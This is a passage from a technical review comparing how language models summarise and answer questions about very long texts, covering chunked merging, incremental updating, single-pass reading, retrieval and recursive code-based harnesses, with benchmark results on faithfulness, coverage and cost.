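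However, when the models had the full text, their summaries drew more on the ending than the human ones did. On a scale where 0 is the start of a novel and 1 is the end, the average position of the material in the human summaries was 0.54. For the models, it was 0.57 with the full text and 0.53 from memory. The difference is small, but having the full text made the models' summaries less like the human ones, and larger models emphasised the ending more. Claude 2 showed the same tendency in 2023 with its 88,000-token chunks.

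Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for detailed summaries of 25 classics, once from the full text and once from memory. The two models then judged which summary was more complete, and the researchers read a sample themselves. The full-text summary usually won, but for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which is close to 600,000 tokens long, some combinations of writer and judge strongly favoured the summary from memory. Gemini's summaries of *The Divine Comedy* from the full text sometimes broke off early, though it had room to write more. The models had probably read many summaries of these books in training, which would help them summarise from memory, but having the full text should still have made their summaries at least as complete.

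Omission is also the main problem in legal work. In *Gavel*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) gave 12 models the documents of 100 American civil rights cases, which ranged from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. They compared the models' summaries with expert ones on 26 items, such as the filing date and the terms of any settlement. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 55.3% of what the experts reported, and 66.6% of what it reported matched their summaries. On the longer cases, most of the leading models wrote 500 to 800 words, while the experts wrote about 1,200, so some of the omissions may come from writing too little.

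Dou and colleagues also had models read each case in chunks of 16,000 tokens and fill in a checklist. This method found 28 percentage points more of the experts' items than the summaries of the five leading models did on average, and 37 points more for settlements. *AstroMLab 5* (2025), which summarised over 400,000 astrophysics papers, switched to compressing each paper in chunks because whole-paper summaries often left out details of the methods, but it published no measurements of the difference.

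A checklist is easier to make complete than a summary, because it has no length limit and doesn't have to read well. The chunked checklists also collected wrong entries that carried over from one chunk to the next. The best of them scored 38.8 overall, compared with 46.9 when GPT-4.1 read the whole case and looked for one item at a time, but the models were different, so it's hard to say how much of the gap is due to the method. Dou and colleagues suggest filling in a checklist first and then writing the summary from it, but they have not tested whether the summary would keep the details.

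## Which approach gives the more faithful summary?

A summary can cover every chapter of a novel and still get the plot wrong. When a model merges or updates summaries, it rewrites its own earlier text, so a mistake can carry over from one step to the next. In a single pass, the model handles far more text at once and can overlook or confuse details. When researchers changed only the method and kept the same model, a single pass was more faithful on short collections of documents. For whole books, the evidence is weaker and partly contradictory.

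### How false statements get in

*LongNovel* (2026), a set of true and false summaries of novels for testing error detectors, sorts false statements into eight types. These include wrong names, numbers, relationships, times and causes, and invented events. Any method can produce all of these errors, but the usual reasons differ.

When a model summarises chunks separately, it can misread a chunk because it lacks context from the others. Suppose that in chunk 20 of the mystery novel, the butler tells the police he saw the lawyer in the study, and in chunk 21 he admits he was lying. A model that has only chunk 20 will probably report the lie as a fact. GPT-3 made a similar mistake when it turned an invitation to dance into a marriage proposal.

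Merging can create errors even when every chunk summary is correct. One summary might mention that Mr Hale is in debt, and another that Mr Hale inherits the house. If these are father and son but the summaries omit their first names, the merged summary may describe them as one man who is in debt and inherits the house.

A model that updates a running summary can overwrite a correct fact. The summary might correctly state that the gardener burned the will, but when a neighbour claims in a later chunk that the gardener sold it, the model adopts the neighbour's claim. The model can also fail to revise a statement that has become false, especially when the summary is already full. *MaxIM* (2026) trained models to update summaries of scientific papers under a strict length limit. Even the version that kept the most late material included only 26.8% of the claims from chunks 21 to 25.

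A single pass puts the butler's lie and his confession in the same input, but the model may overlook one of them and fill the gap with a guess or with something it learned about the book in training. *End-to-End Long Document Summarization using Gradient Caching* (2025) provides evidence of this kind of recall from training. GPT-4o's film summaries overlapped more with the reference summaries when it received only the title and year (41.9) than with the full script (38.9).

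Fu and colleagues gave models the full text of 25 classics, told them to ignore their memory, and left the title and author out of the instructions. These steps may not be enough to stop a model from using its memory, because it can still recognise *Hamlet* from the text. They compared the summaries only on completeness, so their scores don't measure how many details recalled from memory were wrong.

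Models stay closer to the book when they have its text. When Hicke and colleagues matched summary sentences to the chapters of 150 novels, 23% of the sentences written from the title and author alone matched no chapter, compared with 5% when the models had the full text. An unmatched sentence isn't necessarily false. In the Wikipedia summaries, 9% of sentences had no match, often because they gave background such as the year the novel is set. A sentence can also match a chapter but misreport it.

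### How errors accumulate

Suppose 98% of the claims in a summary stay correct at each step. After four steps, $0.98^4 \approx 0.92$, so about 92% are still correct. The 190,000-token book described earlier needs more steps. With pairwise merging, a claim can go through one chunk summary and six merges, which leaves about 87% of such claims correct. With updating, a claim from the first chunk goes through 47 steps, which leaves about 39% correct. These figures apply only to claims that reach the final summary. Most claims drop out along the way, which makes the summary less complete but not false.

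The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that no later step corrects them. These assumptions may both be wrong. If the same difficult claims go wrong every time, perhaps because they involve characters with similar names, 98% of claims are still correct after all four steps. Errors can also spread, because once a summary has confused the two Hales, the next merge may credit the son with everything his father did. More than 2% of the claims then go wrong at that step, and fewer than 92% are still correct after all four.

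Later steps can also remove errors. Another summary in the same merge may show that there are two Hales, or the model may drop the false claim when it shortens the text. In Wu and colleagues' tree, errors seem to have built up faster than later steps removed them, though their ratings covered overall quality, not just faithfulness.

A single pass has only one step, but that step can be much harder. If 88% of its claims are correct, it does worse than four steps that are each 98% accurate.

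### The same model with different methods

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, compared methods using the same model, GPT-4o. They had it summarise scientific papers and sets of news articles or abstracts in a single pass, by updating, and by merging summaries either two at a time or all at once. MiniCheck, a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a statement, then scored every summary sentence against each document or section of the source. Each sentence's final score was the highest of these.

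Merging and updating produced less faithful summaries than the single pass on all five collections. With updating, GPT-4o tended either to keep its summary of the first document or to concentrate on the last document, so the final summary included nothing from some of the documents in between.

The inputs averaged only about 800 to 7,600 words. At that length, splitting them can do little to help the model read, but it still adds steps where errors can occur. Wan and colleagues also did not tune their instructions thoroughly. Their scoring may have penalised some true sentences, because a sentence that combines facts from two documents may not have full support in either one.

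Two other sources disagree about the value of chunks. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) found that summaries made from 200- or 500-word chunks were less truthful than notes a system built up during the conversation. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends merging to reduce false statements, because a long input can spread a model's attention too thinly. That argument applies better to a whole book than to the short texts in Wan and colleagues' test.

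*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) did use long texts: 151 sets of American court documents, averaging about 156,000 tokens, and 194 books published after 2022, averaging about 133,000. Both came with expert-written summaries. The models were the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

Ou and Lapata put some of the original text back at every merge and tried three ways of choosing it:

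- **Extraction:** a small trained model picks the key sentences of each chunk.
- **Retrieval:** software uses the chunk's summary as a search query and selects the most similar passages from that chunk.
- **Citation:** the model cites numbered passages as it writes its summary, and the most cited ones move up to the next level.

They then either added the chosen text to the summaries as evidence or used it in place of the summaries. Two scores measured the results. AlignScore estimates how well the source supports a summary. PRISMA breaks the summary and the expert's version into single facts and measures how much the two sets agree, so it reflects coverage as well as accuracy. The table shows the results for the larger model.

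| Method | Legal, AlignScore | Legal, PRISMA | Books, AlignScore | Books, PRISMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 77.6 | 41.5 | 57.9 | 35.2 |
| Ordinary merging | 76.3 | 48.2 | 57.8 | 42.2 |
| Merging summaries that contain citations | 82.7 | 47.3 | 59.2 | 38.8 |
| Extracted sentences added | 79.0 | 49.7 | 58.5 | 45.6 |
| Retrieved passages added | 78.8 | 49.8 | 59.3 | 44.3 |
| Cited passages added | 83.9 | 46.8 | 57.0 | 40.8 |
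| Extracted sentences only | 79.9 | 42.7 | 59.7 | 23.5 |
| Retrieved passages only | 80.3 | 43.8 | 66.7 | 25.4 |
| Cited passages only | 85.8 | 40.6 | 78.4 | 21.8 |

For books, the two scores rank the methods in nearly opposite order. Summaries built only from cited passages were best supported by the source but agreed least with the experts. Ou and Lapata found that summaries built only from source text often dwelt on casual dialogue or descriptions of scenes, which are easy to support but which an expert would leave out. When the smaller model merged only retrieved passages, raising the limit on text in each merge from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens increased its PRISMA score for books from 23.3 to 27.9, still well below the 38.4 it reached when the passages accompanied the summaries.

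Adding extracted sentences to the summaries was modestly better than ordinary merging on both measures. This fits the idea that a model can correct some earlier mistakes when it has access to the original wording.

The comparison with a single pass is less clear. Ordinary merging scored about 7 points higher on PRISMA, but its AlignScore was no better than the single pass's, and with the smaller model it was 5 to 6 points worse. The single pass was also at a disadvantage because Ou and Lapata cut its input to fit Llama's 128,000-token window. It therefore missed part of many texts, which can lower its PRISMA score without making any statement false. Xu and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 70B handles inputs of that length badly. Both problems would be smaller for a current model with a million-token window.

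Ou and Lapata checked the claims by hand for only one book, Lucy Score's *Things We Hide from the Light*. The book supported 72.7% of the claims when extracted sentences accompanied the summaries, 60.0% for the single pass, 59.1% for ordinary merging and 48.8% when extracted sentences replaced the summaries. The percentages for the best method and ordinary merging are consistent with 22 claims each, which would make the gap three claims.

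No published study seems to have compared these methods on whole novels using one current model and people who know the books.

### What readers found in 26 new novels

*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) is the largest human evaluation, and all the summaries it tested were made by merging. It recruited 14 people who had already read one or more recent novels for pleasure, so they didn't have to be paid to read them. The books were too new for the models to have learned about them in training. Five models summarised each of 26 books, which averaged about 121,000 tokens.

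GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 short, self-contained claims. The readers labelled every claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, gave their reasons and quoted evidence from the book where they could. Each reader received $200 for judging the five summaries of one book, which took about 11 hours.

| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Chunks in an average book | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful |
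|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 60 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 60 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 60 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 2 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 1 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% |

Claude 3 Opus had by far the best result, and it was close to a single-pass result because most of the books fitted into one chunk of 180,000 tokens. But no model summarised the books with more than one chunk size, so Claude 3 Opus may have done better because it is a more accurate model. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are a closer comparison because they are related. Their shares of faithful claims were almost the same, even though GPT-4 needed about 60 chunks and GPT-4 Turbo needed two. If merging had caused most of the errors, GPT-4 Turbo should have done better, unless reading longer chunks added as many errors as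 less merging avoided.

Of the 205 unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed, about 39% concerned the state of a character or relationship and 32% concerned events. One summary described a confrontation that never happens, between a dead writer's mother and the woman who sold the writer's manuscript. Another described a marriage as a brief affair. About half of the unfaithful claims contradicted no single sentence in the book, so readers had to infer from the story that they were wrong. Readers marked every claim as faithful in only five of the 130 summaries.

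Readers also complained of missing information in 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 85% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Depending on the model, a third to two thirds of summaries left out key events. Mistakes in chronology were common, though less so for the two models with large chunks. Claude 3 Opus overemphasised the ending in at least 20% of its summaries. The other models sometimes confused characters with people named in the pages after the story, such as those in the dedication or the author's biography. Removing those pages before summarising would be an easy fix.

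### Where in the text, and at what level of detail

A single pass can also be more faithful to some parts of a text than to others. Wan and colleagues tested this by finding the document that best supported each summary sentence, which separates faithfulness from coverage. If five sentences each report a different document accurately, the summary is fully faithful, even though each document supports only a fifth of it.

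On four of the six collections tested, sentences about the middle documents were generally less faithful than those about the first and last. In Summary of a Haystack, where each collection has about 88,000 words, GPT-4o's summaries scored 62.7 for faithfulness with the most important documents at the beginning, 66.5 with them in the middle and 84.6 with them at the end. On the sets of scientific papers, faithfulness fell as the input included more sections, then rose again once the model began to concentrate on the later ones.

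Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, looked at detail as well as position. Their test, HAMLET, uses 16 novels averaging 101,000 tokens. GPT-4o arranged the important facts of each 4,000-token chunk in a three-level tree, with a central theme at the root, supporting ideas or plot lines as branches, and specific facts as leaves. Six models then read a whole novel in one pass and answered questions about particular chunks with short summaries.

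For questions about the story, the models' summaries included 77% to 95% of the root facts, 43% to 64% of the branch facts and 15% to 38% of the leaf facts. Recall was up to 10 percentage points lower for details from the middle of the book than for those from the beginning or end.

Faithfulness hardly depended on the level of detail. For questions about the story, it averaged 50% for sentences about root facts, 56% for branch facts and 60% for leaf facts. Vague statements about themes were therefore no more likely to be faithful than specific ones. Sentences that matched none of the listed facts were the least faithful, at 27%.

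These percentages probably understate how faithful the summaries were. Deng and colleagues checked each sentence against only the chunk that the question came from, so a true statement from elsewhere in the novel could count as unsupported. This would particularly affect the sentences that matched none of the chunk's facts. However, the automatic verdicts on faithfulness agreed with expert judgements 91.6% of the time. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so the results are a poor guide to current models.

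### Single-pass summaries by newer models

Training models to reason before they answer seems to make their summaries more faithful. Deng and colleagues found that a reasoning version of Qwen 2.5 scored 13 points higher on faithfulness than the ordinary version, but 7 points lower on recall of important content. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) also found that models with built-in reasoning wrote the most faithful summaries, with the clearest advantage on long texts. People rated GPT-5's faithfulness at 4.42, the highest of the five systems they judged.

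People still write more faithful summaries than language models do. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. The sources included Chinese web novels, news articles and European laws. Raters saw the source and all six summaries in random order, and did not know that a person had written one of them. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher for coherence. Readers who judge a summary by how well it reads may therefore trust it too much.

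Raters probably could not check every claim about a long web novel against its text, so the result for novels is less certain than the results from readers who knew the books. Liu and colleagues also asked each model to compare its draft with the source and correct any mistakes. On a sample of 120 texts, this lowered the human summaries' win rate on faithfulness from 68% to 64%. The models tended to remove uncertain content, which sometimes made the summary less complete.

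## Which approach answers questions about a large corpus better?

Unlike a request for a summary, a question specifies what to look for. How useful that is depends on how much of the corpus the answer requires. An answer may require one passage (the date of a letter), a few linked passages (how the thief got into the study), every record (how many complaints mention a fault) or every pair of records (which complaints describe the same incident).

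*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) sorts questions by how the work of answering them grows with the text. If a corpus doubles in size, a question about one fact or a few linked facts needs no more evidence, a question about every record needs twice as many judgements, and a question about every pair of records needs about four times as many comparisons. For example, 1,000 records form 499,500 pairs, and 2,000 records form 1,999,000.

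Harnesses have their clearest advantage on questions that involve every record, where a program can do the counting. On other questions, the best method depends on the model and the task, and other methods often struggle to outperform a strong model that reads the text directly.

### Every record and every pair

OOLONG, a test that Bertsch and colleagues released in 2025, has questions that cover all the records in a text. In the part that Zhang and colleagues used, the text is a long list of short, dated questions from numbered users. Each entry belongs to one of six categories, such as location, numeric value or human being, but the list doesn't show which. A typical task would be to count the entries that ask about a location, such as "Where is Lake Como?" Because the categories aren't given, the model has to classify nearly every entry to get the total.

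For OOLONG-Pairs, Zhang and colleagues wrote 20 harder questions about the same kind of list. One asks for all pairs of users in which both have at least one entry about a numeric value or a location. If user 17 asks how tall Everest is, user 52 asks where Lake Como is and user 80 asks who wrote *Emma*, the answer is the pair (17, 52). With more users the answer becomes very long, and in one run that Zhang and colleagues show, it contained 10,731 pairs.

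For this question, only the list of pairs grows with the square of the length, although the paper describes the work as growing that fast. The model needs to judge each entry once, and a short program can then write out the pairs. A model without a program has to write out thousands of pairs, so the test partly measures whether a method can produce a very long answer.

### Reading a text through code

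In a recursive language model, the main model never receives the whole text. It works on the text by writing code:

1. Software stores the text as a variable in a Python session, which runs code piece by piece and remembers the results.
2. The model receives the question, the length of the text and instructions for getting at it.
3. The model writes code that prints a passage, searches for a word or cuts the text into slices.
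4. The code can also call a language model on a slice, or on thousands of slices in a loop, and store the replies in new variables.
5. Software runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of whatever the code prints.
6. The model writes more code, or names a variable as the final answer.

The partial results stay in variables, so they don't have to fit in the main model's context window, and the final answer can be longer than the model could write in one call.

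One question was who had won a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. The answer was in a corpus of 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. GPT-5 wrote code to search for "festival", "beauty pageant" and the names of some likely dishes and places. It then called a model to read one promising document. That model returned the winner's name, and GPT-5 made two more calls to confirm the answer. The whole search cost $0.079.

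Zhang and colleagues compared this harness with direct reading, which corresponds to single-pass reading, and with compaction, which is similar to incremental updating. The compaction agent read until its window was full, summarised what it had read, and then continued. GPT-5 was the main model throughout, but the cheaper GPT-5-mini handled the recursive calls, and the still cheaper GPT-5-nano wrote the compaction summaries. The table shows scores out of 100 and the average cost per question.

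| Task and length in tokens | Direct reading | Compaction | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code, 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($1.31) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| Linked facts in 1,000 documents, 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 ($0.57) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| OOLONG, 131,000 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 0.1 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

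The first two rows are weak evidence of how well GPT-5 reads, because many of the texts about code and all of the document collections were too long for its window of 272,000 tokens. The texts in the last two rows did fit. On OOLONG, the recursive model scored 12 points higher, equivalent to six of the 50 questions, but cost three times as much. On OOLONG-Pairs, the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

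Zhang and colleagues also ran the harness without step 4, so GPT-5 could use code but not call a model on slices. GPT-5 still scored 88.0 on the linked facts, and OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent with the documents in a file, scored 94.0. When the answer depends on a few passages in millions of tokens, search accounts for most of the performance. But on OOLONG, the version without calls scored 36.0, lower than direct reading. Without calls, a model has to sort the entries by keyword, and keywords often don't indicate what a question is about.

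GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs rose to 76.0 when the models it called could start Python sessions and make calls of their own, down to a third level. But the score of Qwen3-Coder, an open model, fell from 48.0 to 26.0 on OOLONG when it went from one level to two, because it often made errors in its code and the extra level multiplied them. It also sometimes made hundreds or thousands of calls for a simple task on which GPT-5 made about ten.

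Recursive runs that go astray make costs hard to predict. With GPT-5, the median recursive run was cheaper than the median direct reading, but a few such runs pushed the average above it. On OOLONG, recursive runs cost $0.43 on average, with a standard deviation twice that.

In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave each model call its own full harness, with files, search and the ability to run code. With GPT-5, their system scored 81.4% on 199 OOLONG questions about texts of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. They compared this with another team's published scores for the same model: 71.8% for a coding agent, 64.4% for a recursive language model and 59.2% for the model given the full text. Four of the 13 text lengths exceeded GPT-5's context window, which lowered the full-text score. The size of the gain is uncertain because Lumer and colleagues did not rerun the other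 methods. They also did not measure the cost of their own runs.

### Four searches with a newer model

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LongHarness Bench*, ran a broader comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much later model than GPT-5. They tested direct reading, the recursive harness and three others. OpenCode and mini-swe-agent are coding agents, which keep the text in files and give the model a command line. ReAct gives the model tools to find passages by meaning and open them. The four tasks are:

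- Trace a program through eight steps by finding the right records among 320 earlier computations. The result of one step often determines what to look for in a later one.
- Find the five people, out of 160, who meet every one of three to five conditions. The evidence is scattered over many documents, and other people meet all the conditions but one.
- Find the 15 memos, out of 700, that contradict the rest. If one memo says that Ms Lee teaches Algebra 101 and another gives her a Monday morning class, a third memo that puts the algebra teacher on Friday afternoon must be wrong.
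- Find the five pairs of programs, out of 200 programs, that always produce the same output. The model does not know how many pairs there are.

The texts ranged from about 65,000 to 128,000 tokens, so each fitted in one call. An answer counted only if it was completely right, so a model that found 14 of the 15 memos scored nothing for that question. The table shows the share of correct answers and the average cost per question.

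| Task | Direct reading | Recursive model | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a program | 94% ($0.65) | 76% ($1.47) | 96% ($1.37) | 88% ($1.02) | 82% ($0.87) |
| People who meet all conditions | 58% ($0.69) | 44% ($0.66) | 56% ($1.72) | 42% ($0.32) | 32% ($1.40) |
| Contradictory memos | 44% ($1.17) | 92% ($7.23) | 10% ($3.11) | 100% ($0.58) | 6% ($2.77) |
| Equivalent programs | 44% ($0.78) | 2% ($7.86) | 0% ($5.41) | 42% ($1.34) | 52% ($2.68) |
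| Average | 60% ($0.82) | 53.5% ($4.30) | 40.5% ($2.90) | 68% ($0.82) | 43% ($1.93) |

Only mini-swe-agent had a higher average than direct reading, and its whole lead came from the memo task. On the other three tasks together, direct reading averaged 65% and mini-swe-agent 57%. A developer who picked a harness by the average could get worse answers on most tasks.

The memos are well suited to checking with a program. Each collection contains 440 claims that can be checked by combining two other statements, and 15 of these claims are false. A model that reads directly has to find both statements for hundreds of claims without making a single mistake. With mini-swe-agent, the model collected the facts in a table and wrote a script that combined them and checked the claims. This cost half as much as direct reading, where most of the cost came from the 44,000 tokens of reasoning that the model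 wrote. With mini-swe-agent, it wrote about 13,000.

That is probably too few to copy out the 2,500 statements in the memos, so the scripts must have extracted many of them by matching their wording. Pham and colleagues generated the statements by computer, with several fixed phrasings for each type of relationship. Real employees would vary their wording more, and a script would miss more of their statements. The recursive harness, which sent slices of the memos to other model calls, also scored well, at 92%, but cost twelve times as much as mini-swe-agent.

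On the equivalent programs, the same recursive harness fell to 2%. It used its calls to work out what each program was for and sorted the programs into groups. Pham and colleagues had built every collection from ten groups of 20 similar programs, most of them altered copies that behave slightly differently. For example, one program might count the values greater than or equal to a target, while its near-copy counts only the greater values. Perfect sorting would cut the possible pairs from 19,900 to 1,900 but leave all the hard comparisons. The harness spent much of its effort on sorting and reached the comparisons with too many candidates.

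In OOLONG-Pairs, a program can form the pairs using only the category of each entry, although the question looks similar. By contrast, a short description of what a program does omits the detail that distinguishes it from its near-copies. The descriptions therefore cause what Xu and colleagues call task loss, which no later step can repair.

ReAct had the highest score on the equivalent programs because a search that starts from one program finds others with the same apparent purpose, even if they are written very differently. The scores in the table are all multiples of 2%, so each task probably had 50 questions. With that few, ReAct's 8-point lead over direct reading could be chance, but the collapse in the recursive harness's score is too large to be.

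### Ordinary questions about long texts

Pham and colleagues designed their tasks to bring out differences between harnesses, so they also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 questions from each of two existing tests. One was OOLONG, with texts of about 131,000 tokens drawn from eight datasets. The other was LongBench-v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts of many kinds, where the answer usually depends on a few pieces of evidence. Most of the sampled LongBench-v2 questions had the test's "hard" rating.

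| Method | OOLONG | LongBench-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 64% ($0.69) | 62% ($0.53) |
| Recursive model | 78% ($3.70) | 62% ($0.64) |
| OpenCode | 74% ($2.08) | 60% ($0.46) |
| mini-swe-agent | 86% ($0.22) | 68% ($0.19) |
| ReAct | 70% ($0.75) | 68% ($0.35) |

On LongBench-v2, the best and worst methods were only four questions apart, so the choice of method made no clear difference to accuracy, but mini-swe-agent cost about a third as much as direct reading. On OOLONG, every harness scored higher than direct reading, and mini-swe-agent led by 22 points at less than a third of the cost.

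These prices also indicate roughly how much the model read. At the rate Pham and colleagues used, $4 per million input tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol costs about $0.52 to read 131,000 tokens once. An average of $0.22 therefore suggests that much of the text never reached the model and that code sorted many of the entries. GPT-5 had done badly on OOLONG when it had only code to work with. The newer model may write better rules, or the other datasets, one of which asks about spam, may be easier to sort by keyword.

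The same shortcut can fail. In the search for people who meet every condition, mini-swe-agent cost $0.32, again less than the price of reading the whole text once, but its accuracy was 16 points below direct reading. In this task, a person who likes watermelon counts as someone who enjoys fruit, but a person with a watermelon-scented candle doesn't. A search for "fruit" would miss the first person, and a search for "watermelon" would find both people.

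### Weaker models gain more and pay more

GPT-5.6 Sol was by far the best direct reader of the five models that Pham and colleagues tested. The others gained more from a harness, with one exception:

| Model | Direct reading | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60% ($0.82) | 68% ($0.82) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% ($0.16) | 25% ($0.55) |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5% ($0.95) | 42.5% ($3.00) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% ($0.34) | 38.5% ($7.06) |
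| Kimi-K2.6 | 0% ($0.64) | 1.5% ($5.65) |

Counting only completely correct answers makes the weaker models look worse at reading than they are, since a model that usually found four of the five people would still score zero. The best harness for each model was also chosen after the results were known, but gains of 33 and 38.5 points are too large for that selection to explain.

The weaker models were not good value even with a harness. Qwen3.8-27B with its best harness cost more than eight times as much per question as direct reading by GPT-5.6 Sol and answered far fewer questions correctly. It used millions of input tokens per question, and Pham and colleagues priced them all at the full rate because they had no discounted rate for repeated input to this model. Direct reading with the stronger model was the cheaper way to get accurate answers, but someone who has to run a small model on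 private documents may not have that option.

### When reading less is enough

Retrieval gives the model the least text to read, but it can miss passages that don't resemble the question. Singh and Weems (2026), in *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents*, tried to reduce such misses by searching in stages. Their software compares the question with a short summary of each chapter, picks the most promising chapters, and searches for passages within them. It then adds the text around the best passages, up to 1,500 tokens. The software uses the summaries only to find evidence, and the model answers from the original text.

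On 179 multiple-choice questions about articles from the QuALITY test, this method scored 81.0%, a model that received the whole article scored 79.3%, and ordinary retrieval scored 70.4%. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance, so this method matched full reading with about a quarter of the text. But the articles have only 5,000 to 7,000 tokens, so reading a whole one takes little compute and gives the model little difficulty. They also have no chapters, so the researchers had to divide them artificially.

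Staged retrieval did less well on book-length texts. On 1,526 questions about 60 old novels, most of them over 200,000 tokens long, it scored 55.7% and ordinary retrieval 56.8%. Singh and Weems did not run the same model on the full novels. They could cite full-text scores only from older models on a partly different set of books, and the best was GPT-4's 71.8%. Ordinary retrieval correctly answered 84.2% of questions about settings but only 29.6% of those that required counting how often something happens, because a few passages are not enough to answer them. Staged retrieval did only slightly better on the counting questions, at 31.5%.

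A single search can also miss linked facts, because the second fact may not look relevant until the first is known. *PI-Mem* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a model read the chunks more than once. The model reads all the chunks in parallel, each with the question and a shared set of notes. For each chunk, it returns new evidence or reports that there is none, and a further call merges the evidence into the notes. The model then rereads every chunk with the updated notes, for up to three rounds.

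In the mystery novel, the model would probably note from chunk 41 in the first round that someone had unlocked the study. In the second round, unlike in ordinary merging, it would reread chunk 3 with that note in its input and could recognise the brass key as evidence.

The table shows how often the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B correctly answered questions that require linking facts. Irrelevant documents pad the input to each length.

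| Method | 7,000 tokens | 112,000 tokens | 896,000 tokens | 3.6 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 87.5% | 78.1% | 37.5% | 29.7% |
| Retrieval | 84.4% | 46.9% | 53.1% | 43.8% |
| Incremental updating | 84.4% | 79.7% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| Repeated parallel reading | 87.5% | 84.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% |

At 7,000 tokens, splitting brought no gain. At 3.6 million, both splitting methods scored more than twice as high as direct reading, and repeated reading was six times as fast as updating because it could process the chunks in parallel. However, the comparison favours splitting because Liu and colleagues had trained the model to use both splitting methods on this kind of question, but not for direct reading or retrieval. The test also used only 64 questions per length, so repeated reading's lead over updating is uncertain.

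### The summary that beat the document

In *Highlight-Then-Summarize*, Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-Flash questions about documents that averaged about 15,000 tokens, and varied the model's input. Their results seem to favour summaries even for texts that fit easily in the context window.

| Input to Qwen3.5-Flash | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The document | 72.6% |
| A 460-token summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.0% |
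| The document and Claude's summary | 96.7% |
| The document and its own 140-token summary | 69.3% |
| The document and its own 600-token summary | 77.8% |
| The document and its own 1,040-token summary | 85.9% |

A summary 3% as long as the document raised the score by 20 points. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that summary with access to the whole document and the question, so the summary may simply contain the answer. In that case, the 93.0% score largely measures how well Claude extracts answers from the document. Xia and colleagues don't report a score for Claude answering the questions itself, which would have shown how much of the gain came from using a stronger model.

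Two of their results suggest that a stronger summariser is not the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model than Sonnet from the same family, scored 89.0% with the document and 97.4% with only Sonnet's summary. Qwen3.5-Flash gained 13.3 points from its own longest summary without help from another model, although the extra call let it do more work on the problem before answering. Its shortest summary lowered its score by 3.3 points, perhaps because the summary left out necessary evidence or drew attention to the wrong part of the document.

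The effect of knowing the question is harder to rule out, because every summary in the experiment was written with the question known. In 2021 tests by Wu and colleagues, summaries that GPT-3 wrote with the question in view contained the answer nearly three times as often as ordinary ones. The experiment's gain therefore supports using one call to gather evidence and another to answer, much like the recitation that Du and colleagues tried. It doesn't show that a company could summarise its documents once, discard them and answer later questions better. The model also has to read the full document for each new question, so the short summary saves little.

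### Splitting as the model's own choice

In 2021, Wu and colleagues used a tree with the same form for every book and every question. In the newer harnesses, the model decides whether to split the text, where to cut it and what to ask about each piece. The old procedure is still one of its options. In their instructions for GPT-5, Zhang and colleagues suggest cutting the text into chunks, asking a question about each and combining the answers in a last call, but the model can search for a word instead, as it did for the stew festival. The code and the calls leave a record, though a person may not be able to follow it.

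This freedom helps only if the model chooses well. Zhang and colleagues found that the first way a model split an OOLONG task strongly influenced its final score, even though it could change course later, and that examples in the instructions improved that first choice. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, tested a harness with only two tools, one to read a range of the text and one to start a fresh copy of the model on a subtask. Untrained models used it badly. Some tried to read the whole text in one context even when it could not fit, or gave a copy the same question they had received. Claude Opus 4.6 divided the text sensibly but started so many copies that a test of 100 questions cost more than $300, and its counts were still too high.

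Sandlund then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, on examples of three strategies. If order does not matter in a task, the model halves the text repeatedly until each piece fits in one call, then combines the results up the tree. If order does matter, it works through the text in sequence and passes a running result to the next copy of the model. When a cut falls in the middle of a record, the model reads a little further until the record is complete.

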